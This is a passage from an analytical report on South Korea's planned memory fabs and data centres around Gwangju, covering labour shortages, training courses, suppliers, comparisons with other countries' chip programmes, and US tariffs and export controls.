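서울신문's *2030년 팹 가동 앞둔 전남광주…반도체 인력난 ‘비상’* (2026) puts the need much higher, at about 90,000 field workers, and compares it with the 800 to 1,000 people who leave the region's vocational high schools each year. The gap is less severe than this comparison suggests, because running the fabs takes only a quarter as many people. The 90,000 must therefore include builders, suppliers' staff or both, and many of those jobs would end when construction does.

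The shortage of builders will come first. Fabs need electricians, cleanroom installers and pipefitters who can work with special gases, and 황 reports that there are already too few. The same crews will be busy elsewhere, because SK Hynix plans to start M17 and Y2 in 2027 and Samsung its first Yongin fab in 2028. *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational* (Chiang, 2026) describes a goal of opening all four southwestern fabs within four years, which would require the most builders at once. Staggering the fabs would let one crew move from site to site. In 2023 TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab by a year because it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment.

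Data centres also need construction workers, but few permanent staff. If each gigawatt employed 500 people, the first phase of 8.4 gigawatts would provide 4,200 jobs, or about eight per trillion won invested, compared with 29 per trillion won for the fabs.

### The target of 100,000 chip workers

The government's target is 100,000 chip workers, according to Samil PwC and Lee's briefing from Pusan National University. 서울신문's *반도체 학과 증원·부트 캠프… 정부, 15만명 인재 길러낸다* (2026) gives a higher target of more than 150,000 by 2031, to be trained through larger university departments, company-sponsored courses and short boot camps. It is unclear how the two targets are related. In July 2022, President Yoon's government had already promised 150,000 by 2031.

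That promise followed a forecast by the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association that the industry, which had 176,509 workers in 2021, would need about 127,000 more to reach a total of 304,000 in 2031 (Asia Business Daily, *Surge in Semiconductor Workforce Training*). *韓国における半導体人材育成施策と実態* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2025) cites an expected shortage of 77,000 if the supply of new workers stayed the same. These figures imply that schools and universities were supplying about 50,000 people a decade, or 5,000 a year. SEMI (2023), the chip industry's international association, gives a smaller possible shortage of 54,000.

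The four southwestern fabs would need about 23,000 workers. If South Korea adds 5,000 chip workers a year, that is every new worker for more than four and a half years. At the same staffing level, the ten fabs planned in Yongin would need another 57,500. An additional 100,000 workers would be enough for all 14 fabs, with about 20,000 left for suppliers.

That may be too few people for the suppliers. Hong Sang-jin, who runs the chip training programme at Myongji University, expects automation to limit hiring by Samsung and SK Hynix, and thinks most new jobs will be at companies that make equipment, materials and parts (권 (2026), in *[인터뷰] "10년 뒤 반도체 일자리 '황금밭'은 소재·부품·장비*). The target also sets a number of people without specifying their experience, and someone who has finished a boot camp can't do the work of an engineer who has already brought a fab into production.

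### Why engineers would rather stay near Seoul

Lee Byung-hun of Pohang University of Science and Technology said moving existing engineers is "practically the only way" to get enough expertise for the southwestern fabs. If a third of the staff had to be experienced, the companies would need to move about 1,900 people for the first fab and 7,700 for all four.

Koreans in the industry talk about a "southern limit line", beyond which engineers won't take jobs. People usually draw it around Giheung or Pyeongtaek, where Samsung has fabs. On 29 June the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the new investment had broken the line, according to Bizhankook. But he was talking about where companies plan to build, and the engineers haven't moved yet. SK Hynix manages to staff its fabs in Cheongju, which is south of the line, but Gwangju is more than twice as far from Seoul.

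Engineers who stay near Seoul usually do so because of a spouse's job, their children's schools or an apartment they could never afford to buy back. Those in southern Gyeonggi can also change employers without moving house. Putting both chipmakers on the same site in Gwangju would make that easier there too, though each company would risk losing staff to the other. Neither company seems to have published a survey of how many of its engineers would move.

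### Pay, towns and trains

Yoo Hoi-jun of KAIST says the companies should prepare offers like those that drew Korean engineers to China in the early 2000s: three times the salary, company housing and international schools. The companies can afford this, since paying 7,700 people an extra 100 million won each would cost 0.77 trillion won a year, about 0.1% of the fab budget.

But high pay may not persuade engineers who already earn it to relocate. In 2025 SK Hynix agreed to share 10% of its operating profit with its staff. At the third-quarter rate of profit, that share is about 33 trillion won a year, or more than 900 million won for each of its roughly 35,000 employees. New recruits would live almost anywhere for that much, but an engineer who already earns it near Seoul would get no extra pay by moving. The offer to new recruits will also be worth much less if memory prices fall before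 the fabs open.

At the June briefing, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, asked for better schools and living conditions. The land minister promised towns beside the companies' plants, and the companies are to lead their development. On 29 September President Lee ordered the government to develop housing, schools, health care and cultural facilities alongside the projects, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea puts worker relocation at center of semiconductor, AI strategy* (2026). A July forum on the Gwangju project called for international schools and housing complexes, Financial News (2026) reported.

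Gwangju already has hospitals, schools and about 1.4 million people, so the state doesn't have to build a whole city. Recruitment probably depends most on whether good schools open before the first engineers have to decide whether to move, around 2028 or 2029 for a fab opening in 2030.

The KTX takes a little under two hours from Seoul to Gwangju, which is too long for most people to commute daily but short enough to go home at weekends. This makes it easier to recruit engineers but harder to persuade their families to move with them. After KEPCO moved its headquarters to Naju, next to Gwangju, in 2014, some employees left their families in the Seoul area.

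### Courses that start in 2028

Lee Jong-hwan of Sangmyung University warns that people recruited from elsewhere may leave after a few years. He wants the companies to hire locally and to arrange training with schools and universities in advance. Jung (2026), in *Jeonnam-Gwangju universities launch semiconductor majors ahead of planned tech cluster*, describes what is planned:

- Chonnam National University will open a college for chips and energy in March 2028, with 300 students a year. The first four-year degrees would come in 2032, and later for men who do military service in between.
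- Chosun University will turn its photonic engineering department into a chip programme in 2027, so its first new graduates would finish around 2031.
- Donggang University, a junior college, is preparing a chip department for 2028 and wants to train 100 people a year.
- Korea Polytechnics wants to build a 50 billion won "mini fab" in Gwangju in 2027, where students and workers can practise the whole manufacturing process. In September it was still seeking approval and funding.

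The mini fab is the most useful of these for the first southwestern fab because it could train people who already have a technical education. The local education office is also redesigning vocational high schools around the region's industries, as 고 (2026) reported in *“학교에서 반도체 실무를” 전남광주 산업인재 양성 본격화*. But 1,000 vocational school leavers a year from 2027 to 2030 would supply only 4,000 workers, even if all of them took jobs in chips.

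The region's current training emphasizes packaging. In January Chonnam opened a packaging research centre with equipment from Amkor, which has a plant in Gwangju. Donggang, which also works with Amkor, plans to teach packaging, equipment operation and quality control. Some of this training applies to memory fabs, but etching and depositing layers on a wafer require different skills.

In a contract department, a company pays for students' education and promises them jobs. The Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology has run one with Samsung since 2024, with about 30 students a year on a five-year course. Expanding it could make it the best local source of engineers, but students admitted in 2027 would not finish until 2032. In Seoul, the number of contract places with Samsung and SK Hynix stayed the same for 2027, while other chip departments raised their early-admission places by 20.9%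 (이 (2026), in *[에듀플러스]반도체 인재 경쟁 본격화…“서울권 대학 일반 반도체학과 수시 20% 넘게 늘어*). The extra places increase the national supply of graduates, but also the number who are used to living in Seoul.

Chungcheong started earlier, in September 2025, when its specialist chip high school agreed with the province and a technical university on a joint curriculum, transferable credits and company internships, according to Asia Business Daily's *KoreaTech, South Chungcheong Province, and Meister High School to Establish Semiconductor Talent*.

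Local hiring can also leave other employers short of workers. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangsan District of Jeonnam-Gwangju Discusses Company Transition and Talent Development* reports that officials in Gwangsan, the Gwangju district that contains the airport, discussed in August how to monitor labour shortages if workers leave existing factories for chip jobs.

### What a fab needs nearby

A fab uses so much nitrogen that a gas company usually builds a plant next to it and pipes the gas in. Tankers bring acids and solvents, which are dangerous to move long distances and must stay extremely pure. Plasma wears away quartz and ceramic parts inside the machines, so nearby workshops clean, recoat or replace them. Equipment makers keep engineers close by to deal with breakdowns.

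Distance from suppliers is expensive because a stopped machine can hold up wafers worth far more than the repair. A hypothetical southwestern fab making 40 billion gigabits a year would produce about $208 million of memory a day at autumn 2026 prices, so losing 1% of a day's output would cost about $2 million. Many suppliers are in Yongin, about three hours away by lorry, so spare parts and technicians would have to be in Gwangju before the fab opens.

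Many of these suppliers are small, and Lee Jong-hwan considers incentives for them critical. A supplier that builds for one fab may wait years for the second, with much less cash than Samsung to sustain it. The state could reduce this risk by renting out ready-built factory space, but it would bear the loss if the fabs were delayed.

### The 50% target and imported machines

The government wants South Korea to make 50% of its chip materials, parts and equipment at home. It set this target in July 2022, when it estimated the share at about 30%, and aimed to reach it by 2030. The June briefing doesn't seem to have included a newer figure, so it is hard to tell how much progress Korea has made.

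If equipment accounts for 600 trillion won of the southwestern budget, Korean makers would gain 60 trillion won in sales for every ten percentage points they add to their share of that spending. Some machines will have to come from abroad regardless of the target.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Korean position |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML | No supplier |
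| Coating and developing the light-sensitive layer | Tokyo Electron | SEMES, for less demanding layers |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Small share |
| Depositing thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Wonik IPS, Jusung Engineering |
| Inspecting wafers | KLA | Small share |
| Cleaning wafers | Screen, Tokyo Electron | SEMES |
| Bonding HBM stacks | ASMPT, Besi | Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading supplier |

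ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost more than $200 million each. Korean companies are more likely to gain in cleaning, film deposition and spare parts. The domestic share will also depend on whether officials count foreign companies' factories in Korea as domestic. If they do, the share could rise without any Korean company learning to make a new machine.

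The southeast is the planned base for materials, parts and equipment. Samil PwC's map places power chips, which control electric current in cars and chargers, in Busan, and core materials and parts in Gumi. This offers the memory fabs limited help, because power chips mostly serve carmakers, and gas plants and repair workshops have to be near the fab. Gumi is better suited to supplying the fabs because it already makes silicon wafers, which are light, valuable and easy to send to Gwangju.

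### What happened in Kumamoto

TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, which Kang cited for its fast construction, is on the Japanese island of Kyushu. It began mass production at the end of 2024, about ten months after opening. TSMC planned for about 1,700 workers, including roughly 320 from Taiwan and 200 from its partner Sony, so nearly a third were to come from companies that already ran fabs. The project also offered new graduates starting salaries well above the local norm.

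Kyushu already had a chip industry to draw on. 九州経済産業局 (2022), in *シリコンアイランド九州の更なる発展に向けて*, counted about 1,000 chip-related firms on the island, where 35,939 people worked in chip manufacturing in 2019. The four Gwangju fabs would need nearly two-thirds that number of workers.

Even so, in 2023 the Kyushu office of Japan's economy ministry (九州経済産業局) estimated that the region would be short about 1,000 workers a year until 2032, mainly operators and production engineers, extrapolating from a survey of 141 companies. Companies, schools and officials had formed a training group in 2022, and by early 2024 it had 88 members, including TSMC's Kumamoto company and several suppliers (安浦, 2024, *2023年度 活動報告*). The group was still working to close the gap in October 2025 (九州半導体人材育成等コンソーシアム, 2025, *2025年度 人材育成WG活動 中間報告*).

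A chipmaker can open a fab on time in a region short of workers if it brings experienced people and pays well, but the shortage then falls mostly on other employers, as Gwangsan fears. Finding local suppliers took TSMC longer in Japan. It aimed to buy 60% of its supplies there by 2030, six years after its fab opened, and it could count on Japan's strong chemical and equipment makers. Gwangju would start with fewer suppliers, and its first fab alone would need more than three times as many workers as TSMC's Japanese fab.

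### Supplier investment by late 2026

Lee's briefing names only one supplier investment in the southwest, Amkor's 1 trillion won, which is about 0.1% of the region's 896 trillion won. It is for packaging, so the fabs would have a nearby company to package their finished wafers, but the investment would not provide the gases, chemicals or parts needed to make them. No large gas or chemical company seems to have announced a plant in the region by early December.

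The local government is preparing for suppliers anyway. Gwangsan plans to set up a team to speed up factory permits and wants to help local manufacturers enter the chip business. Mayor Min Hyung-bae said in August that the government and companies were also considering more industrial land in Gwangju's Nam District, Naju and Muan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Min Hyung-bae*.

In Chungcheong, suppliers were beginning to follow Samsung and SK Hynix by mid-November, the Electronic Times reported. President Lee's figure of 23.6 trillion won from another 112 companies covers several industries, but is far more than anything announced for suppliers in the southwest. This is because Samsung has started building in Chungcheong, so suppliers there can see when orders will come, while at the end of November neither chipmaker had signed even a nonbinding agreement for Gwangju.

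## How the plan compares with those of other countries

South Korea plans to invest about 6% of its GDP a year in chips, data centres and related industries. No other large national programme comes close to that share, although TSMC alone invests about as much relative to Taiwan's economy. American investment is much larger in dollars. Four American companies expect to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, while the $880 billion Korean plan would take about a decade.

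### Five rules for a fair comparison

Governments and companies count their programmes in such different ways that the headline totals say little. A fair comparison has to:

1. Use the same period, usually one year.
2. Keep public and private money apart.
3. Count only new money.
4. Compare chips with chips and data centres with data centres.
5. Measure the result against GDP.

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total, up to about $740 billion, is a good test of the rules, which the table applies to these companies and the $880 billion plan. Both sums are private money, so the second rule does not affect the comparison.

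| Step | South Korea | Four American companies | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline total | $880 billion | $740 billion | Korea |
| One year | $88 billion | $740 billion | US, 8 times |
| Data centres only | $36 billion | $740 billion | US, 21 times |
| New money only | $36 billion | About $340 billion | US, 9 times |
| Share of GDP | 2.1% | 1.1% | Korea, 2 times |

The new money is the increase over 2025, when the same four companies and Oracle spent $404 billion, according to *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性について* (Japan's economy ministry, 2026). In March the ministry expected the five to spend $602 billion in 2026, but by October four of them together planned to spend well over that. The table counts all their spending as going to data centres in the United States. This overstates US data-centre investment, because Amazon also builds warehouses and all four build abroad.

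Korea therefore leads in two of these comparisons and trails by a wide margin in the other. The dollar figures are a better guide to who will have the most computing power, and the share of GDP to how much a country is staking on it. Neither measure reflects that the American companies are spending their money now, while most of the Korean money is still only promised.

### The programmes side by side

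The dollar figures below use exchange rates close to late 2026 levels, except Japan's, which uses its ministry's rate of 150 yen to the dollar. The shares are yearly averages, measured against 2025 GDP (2024 for Korea). Some rows overlap, and the rows don't add up to a world total.

| Programme | Sum | Years | Payer | What is built | Gigawatts | GDP share a year | Spent or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
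| South Korea, official total | $1,170 billion | Ten (assumed) | Companies | Memory fabs, data centres, other industry | 18.4 by 2035, partly outside this sum | 6.1% | Work begun on projects worth about 4% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Up to $740 billion | 2026 | Companies | Mostly data centres, worldwide | Not stated | 2.4% | Being spent |
| Stargate, US | $500 billion | 2025–2029 | OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and lenders | Data centres | 10 | 0.4% | First site, in Texas, partly open since 2025 |
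| US chip grants | $39 billion | 2022–2026 | Federal government | Fabs, packaging | None | 0.03% | Most awarded; paid in stages |
| China's third chip fund | $48 billion | 15 from 2024 | State and state banks | Chip industry | None | 0.02% | Not fully published |
| Alibaba, China | $53 billion | Three from 2025 | Company | Cloud and AI | Not stated | 0.1% | Being spent |
| TSMC, Taiwan | $60–64 billion | 2026 | Company | Processor fabs, packaging, partly abroad | None | About 7% | Being spent |
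| Japan's AI and chip framework | $333 billion | Ten | Mostly companies | Fabs, AI | Not stated | 0.7% | First Kumamoto fab open; Rapidus pilot line running |
| InvestAI, EU | €200 billion | Five (assumed) | EU and companies | AI, including large computing centres | Not stated | 0.2% | No "gigafactory" known to be open |
| EU Chips Act | €43 billion | 2023–2030 | EU, member states and companies | Fabs, pilot lines | None | 0.03% | TSMC-led fab in Dresden under construction |
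| Abu Dhabi campus, UAE | About $225 billion (estimate) | Ten (assumed) | State-linked and American companies | Data centres | 5 | 4% | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | About $270 billion (estimate) | To 2034 | State company and partners | Data centres | About 6 | 2% | Early sites under construction |

The two Gulf estimates assume $45 billion per gigawatt, in line with the Korean plan, because neither country has published a full budget.

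### Company money and state money

In the United States, as in Korea, companies pay for nearly all of the investment. Federal grants are small compared with private spending, but the government also gives chipmakers a 35% tax credit for fabs and equipment if construction starts by the end of 2026. Korea's credit for large companies is 20%.

The closest parallel to Korea's plan is Taiwan's TSMC, a single company whose investment matters to the whole economy. TSMC spent $13.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to spend $60 to $64 billion for the year, according to JRJ's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix have together budgeted roughly 130 trillion won ($99 billion), so they already invest about 1.6 times as much as TSMC.

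TSMC is more cautious in its promises and sets its capital budget one year at a time. In October it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% but left that budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). Its largest recent pledge was abroad, in Arizona, where it added $100 billion to its plans in July for a total of $265 billion (Yang, 2026, *TSMC sees structural AI growth, expands Arizona capex*). The extra money is for at least four more fabs and for packaging (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

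The Chinese state started the country's chip industry, but the memory boom now matters more than the state's chip funds. The DRAM maker CXMT earned a gross profit of about 106 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, nearly a third of the 344 billion yuan in the third national fund. If prices hold, CXMT can pay for its own expansion without subsidies. China's data-centre policy resembles Korea's in that the government has steered new centres toward inland regions with cheap power since 2022. Those centres have trouble getting the best processors because the United States restricts their export.

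Japan's government carries more of the risk. It has promised about 10 trillion yen of public support by fiscal 2030, which it hopes will bring total public and private investment to more than 50 trillion yen over ten years. It promised up to 476 billion yen for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, roughly 40% of the cost. It also plans to put about 2.9 trillion yen into Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that aims to mass-produce leading-edge processors in Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus has never run a commercial fab and will have to win customers from TSMC.

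Japan wants domestic chip production to reach 15 trillion yen ($100 billion) a year by 2030, up from 9.4 trillion yen in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Korea is starting from a much stronger position, although its sales would be lower at 2025 prices.

The European Union has the weakest programme relative to its size. InvestAI, launched in February 2025, includes €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Chips Act's target is 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors noted in 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7%. Intel has cancelled its planned fab in Magdeburg, which would have been the largest new one. The act's successor, Chips Act 2.0, can provide little new EU money before the next long-term budget starts in 2028.

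The Gulf states have capital, land and energy but no large chipmakers. They buy memory chips from Korea and compete with it for data-centre tenants. OpenAI is already a partner in the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, while in November it was still negotiating over a site in Jangseong. If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches 5 gigawatts, it could cost about 40% of the UAE's yearly GDP, close to the share of Korea's GDP that its 18.4 gigawatts would cost.

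### What is different about Korea

Korea's main strength is memory chips. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) says two Korean companies have more than 70% of the world DRAM market and 51% of NAND flash memory sales (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). The DRAM figure seems slightly out of date, since TrendForce's shares for the third quarter of 2026 add up to 66.5%. Even so, only Taiwan, in advanced processors, and the Netherlands, in lithography machines, are as dominant in a product that every AI data centre depends on.

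The plan depends on very few companies, mainly Samsung and SK. Taiwan's chip spending is even more concentrated, but TSMC can delay a fab in Arizona without disrupting a national plan for regional growth.

Other governments also have regional development aims, and Japan's ministry praises the effect of new fabs on Kumamoto and Hokkaido. Korea has gone further by reserving support for clusters outside the capital region and then choosing a site that an air base still occupies. American cloud companies have no obligation to balance regional development and can build data centres wherever they can get power soonest.

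Korea is weak in processors and AI models. Samil PwC thinks it has also had little presence in advanced packaging, compared with its dominance in memory. The leading models come from American and Chinese companies. The government proposed 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for Korean models in 2027, including GPUs, which is less than 0.5% of what the four American companies are investing in 2026. The funding could produce good models for Korean users and factories, but it is very unlikely to produce a world leader.

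Japan is competing with South Korea for a place among the top three countries in robotics. Its economy ministry wants Japan to be the "third pole" beside the United States and China, with more than 30% of the world market by 2040. Japanese companies already have about 70% of the market for industrial robots, and they make many of the motors and gears that Korea wants to learn to make.

### American tariffs

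On 25 November 2026 the USTR found that 14 economies, including Korea, had policies that create excess manufacturing capacity and burden American trade (USTR, 2026). It made the finding under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to foreign practices the USTR considers unreasonable. In its report on Korea, the USTR named the southwestern fabs and cited faster permits and new power and water infrastructure as examples of state support, according to *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목…'과잉생산 관세' 韓 산업계 새 변수* (박 et al., 2026).

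The proposed duty on Korean goods is up to 15%. Many of these goods already face a 12.5% duty over forced labour, so the new duty would add at most 2.5 percentage points to their rate (The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). The 15% ceiling comes from the 2025 trade deal, in which Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. The USTR says it could raise the rate to 25% if talks fail or Korea breaks its commitments. It will accept written comments until 5 January and hold a hearing on 25 January.

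Memory chips would be exempt from this duty because the proposal excludes goods that fall under Section 232, a separate law on imports and national security (안, 2026, *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). They were also exempt from the forced-labour duty in July (김, 2026, *12.5% 강제노동 관세 피한 반도체*). The cost would therefore fall on other Korean exporters, in effect because of a chip cluster where construction has not started.

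The larger danger for Samsung and SK Hynix is a broad chip tariff under Section 232. In September, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect duties, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). On 4 December, after a ground-breaking at TSMC's site in Arizona, President Trump threatened duties of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

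Korea's trade deal offers some protection because it promises chip tariff terms no worse than competitors get, but *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) points out that this is not an exemption. The promise may be worth little if the exemption depends on building in America, where TSMC has $265 billion of planned investment. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, due to start mass production in the second half of 2029, and Samsung's large project in Texas is for processors. Neither company has a memory fab in the United States, while Micron, their main rival outside Asia, is building fabs in Idaho and New York.

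A tariff would hurt Korea less in a shortage, because the buyers would pay most of it. If the four American companies spent 47% of their capital budgets on memory, TrendForce's figure for big cloud companies, a 25% duty on all that memory would come to about $87 billion a year. The prospect of American companies bearing most of that cost is probably Korea's best protection, and an industry source told 박 and colleagues that an extra chip duty was unlikely for the same reason.

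In a glut, sellers would have to absorb the duty. The hypothetical southwestern fab described earlier breaks even at about $1.06 per gigabit. If it sold everything to the United States and paid a 25% duty itself, it would need a price of about $1.33 to break even.

The companies will also have to decide whether to build in the southwest while the US tariff threat is in force. Construction is supposed to start in 2028, before Trump's term ends in January 2029, although no southwestern fab could open by then. The US government began pressing both chipmakers for more American investment within two weeks of the June announcement (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US*). By September the two governments were discussing chip investment as part of wider trade talks (Wang, 2026, *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*). At current profits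 Samsung and SK Hynix could afford fabs in both countries, but they would find it harder to staff both, or to get enough orders for both if demand weakened. Gwangju has no customers to attract the companies and can't use a tariff to press them to build there.

### Is the southwest excess capacity?

The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, argues that Korea's support and infrastructure are "increasing supply overseas without actually increasing consumption overseas" (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). The Korean ministry answered that companies decide what to build and the state provides infrastructure (Lee, 2026). President Lee replied on 29 November that the world has too few chips (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*).

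The president is right about 2026, and some of the USTR's evidence is out of date. The USTR objects to tax breaks and infrastructure meant to raise chip exports to $200 billion by 2030 (정, 2026, *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목*). Korea exported about $173 billion of chips in 2025, and prices have risen enormously since. Direct support for the southwestern cluster is small, at 6 trillion won over four years, or 0.75% of what the fabs would cost. Korea's tax credits are worth far more than that support, but the American credit is more generous than Korea's.

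It is still unclear whether the world will need four more Korean fabs in the 2030s, and Greer's complaint would be much more convincing in a slump. The government has also made its defence harder by talking about "aggressive" state investment, because officials can't easily take credit for the fabs with voters in Gwangju while telling Washington that the market was responsible. The USTR also objects to preferential lending by state banks, so cheap loans from the National Growth Fund could become evidence in the next investigation.

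The ministry isn't considering major changes to its industrial policies. Its minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said keeping the 15% rate would be "more than a good result". A task force of officials and companies met on 1 December to prepare a response (The Korea Herald's *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity*, 2026).

### Export controls and the plants in China

American export controls affect the plan through the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix already have in China. These plants make an estimated 30 to 40% of the two companies' output, according to *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (Koh, 2026), written for AMRO, a regional economic research office in Singapore. The plants need American machines, and since the end of 2025 the companies have needed yearly US approval to bring in more.

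American licensing policy has already blocked an SK Hynix investment that another American policy was meant to attract. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to build two NAND fabs in upstate New York for about $45 billion, and SK Hynix expected sales from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, to help pay for them. Washington had not granted the licences for the Dalian equipment by December, and Solidigm scrapped the New York fabs.

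The controls partly help the Korean plan. If the Chinese plants can't get newer machines, their products will slowly fall behind, and the companies will need to replace that output somewhere. Korea is the natural place, because a fab there doesn't need an American licence for every upgrade. But some of the new Korean capacity would then replace lost production in China instead of adding to world supply, and Korea would get less growth from its 800 trillion won than the headline suggests.

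### Indispensable or exposed

Caixin Global reports that President Lee expects Korea to become "irreplaceable" as factory data feeds the AI data centres and the results return to factories and robots. Nine of Korea's ten largest export goods in 2024 were already in the top ten in 2005, and Samil PwC hopes that AI chips, robots and data-centre systems will add new ones. Lee Jong-hwan of Sangmyung University thinks Korea must go ahead with its investments at home to keep its lead over Chinese and American competitors, while staying flexible about extra production lines in the United States.

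There is good evidence that customers now depend on Korean memory. They are signing five-year contracts and paying deposits, and Washington has so far kept memory out of two rounds of duties. But this dependence gives Korea only limited bargaining power, since it still had to make the $350 billion pledge and still faces the threat of more tariffs.

The opposite view is that the plan adds to the risk Korea already faces from relying on chips. They made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, before most of the price rise. Koh calculates that China, including Hong Kong, has bought around 60% of Korea's chip exports over the past decade, and warns that relying on China as both market and production base leaves Korea vulnerable to swings in Chinese demand. An industry official told Lee that Korean chipmakers seem likely to be squeezed between the American goals of increasing chip production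 in the United States and reducing advanced chip production in China.

Much of the disagreement is about how long Korea's memory advantage will last. Four more fabs will strengthen Korea's position if Micron and CXMT are still short of capacity or behind on HBM in the mid-2030s. If both have caught up, the fabs will push prices down, and buyers will be able to turn to other suppliers.

The data centres depend on the same AI boom as the memory fabs and HBM plants, which take up about 61% of the official total, so a fall in AI spending would hit both. Robots might be a better hedge, since factories short of workers could buy them even if demand for chatbots fell, but they have received very little of the money. On the present division of funds, the critics have the better case about diversification, though the plan could well make Korea harder to replace while memory stays scarce.
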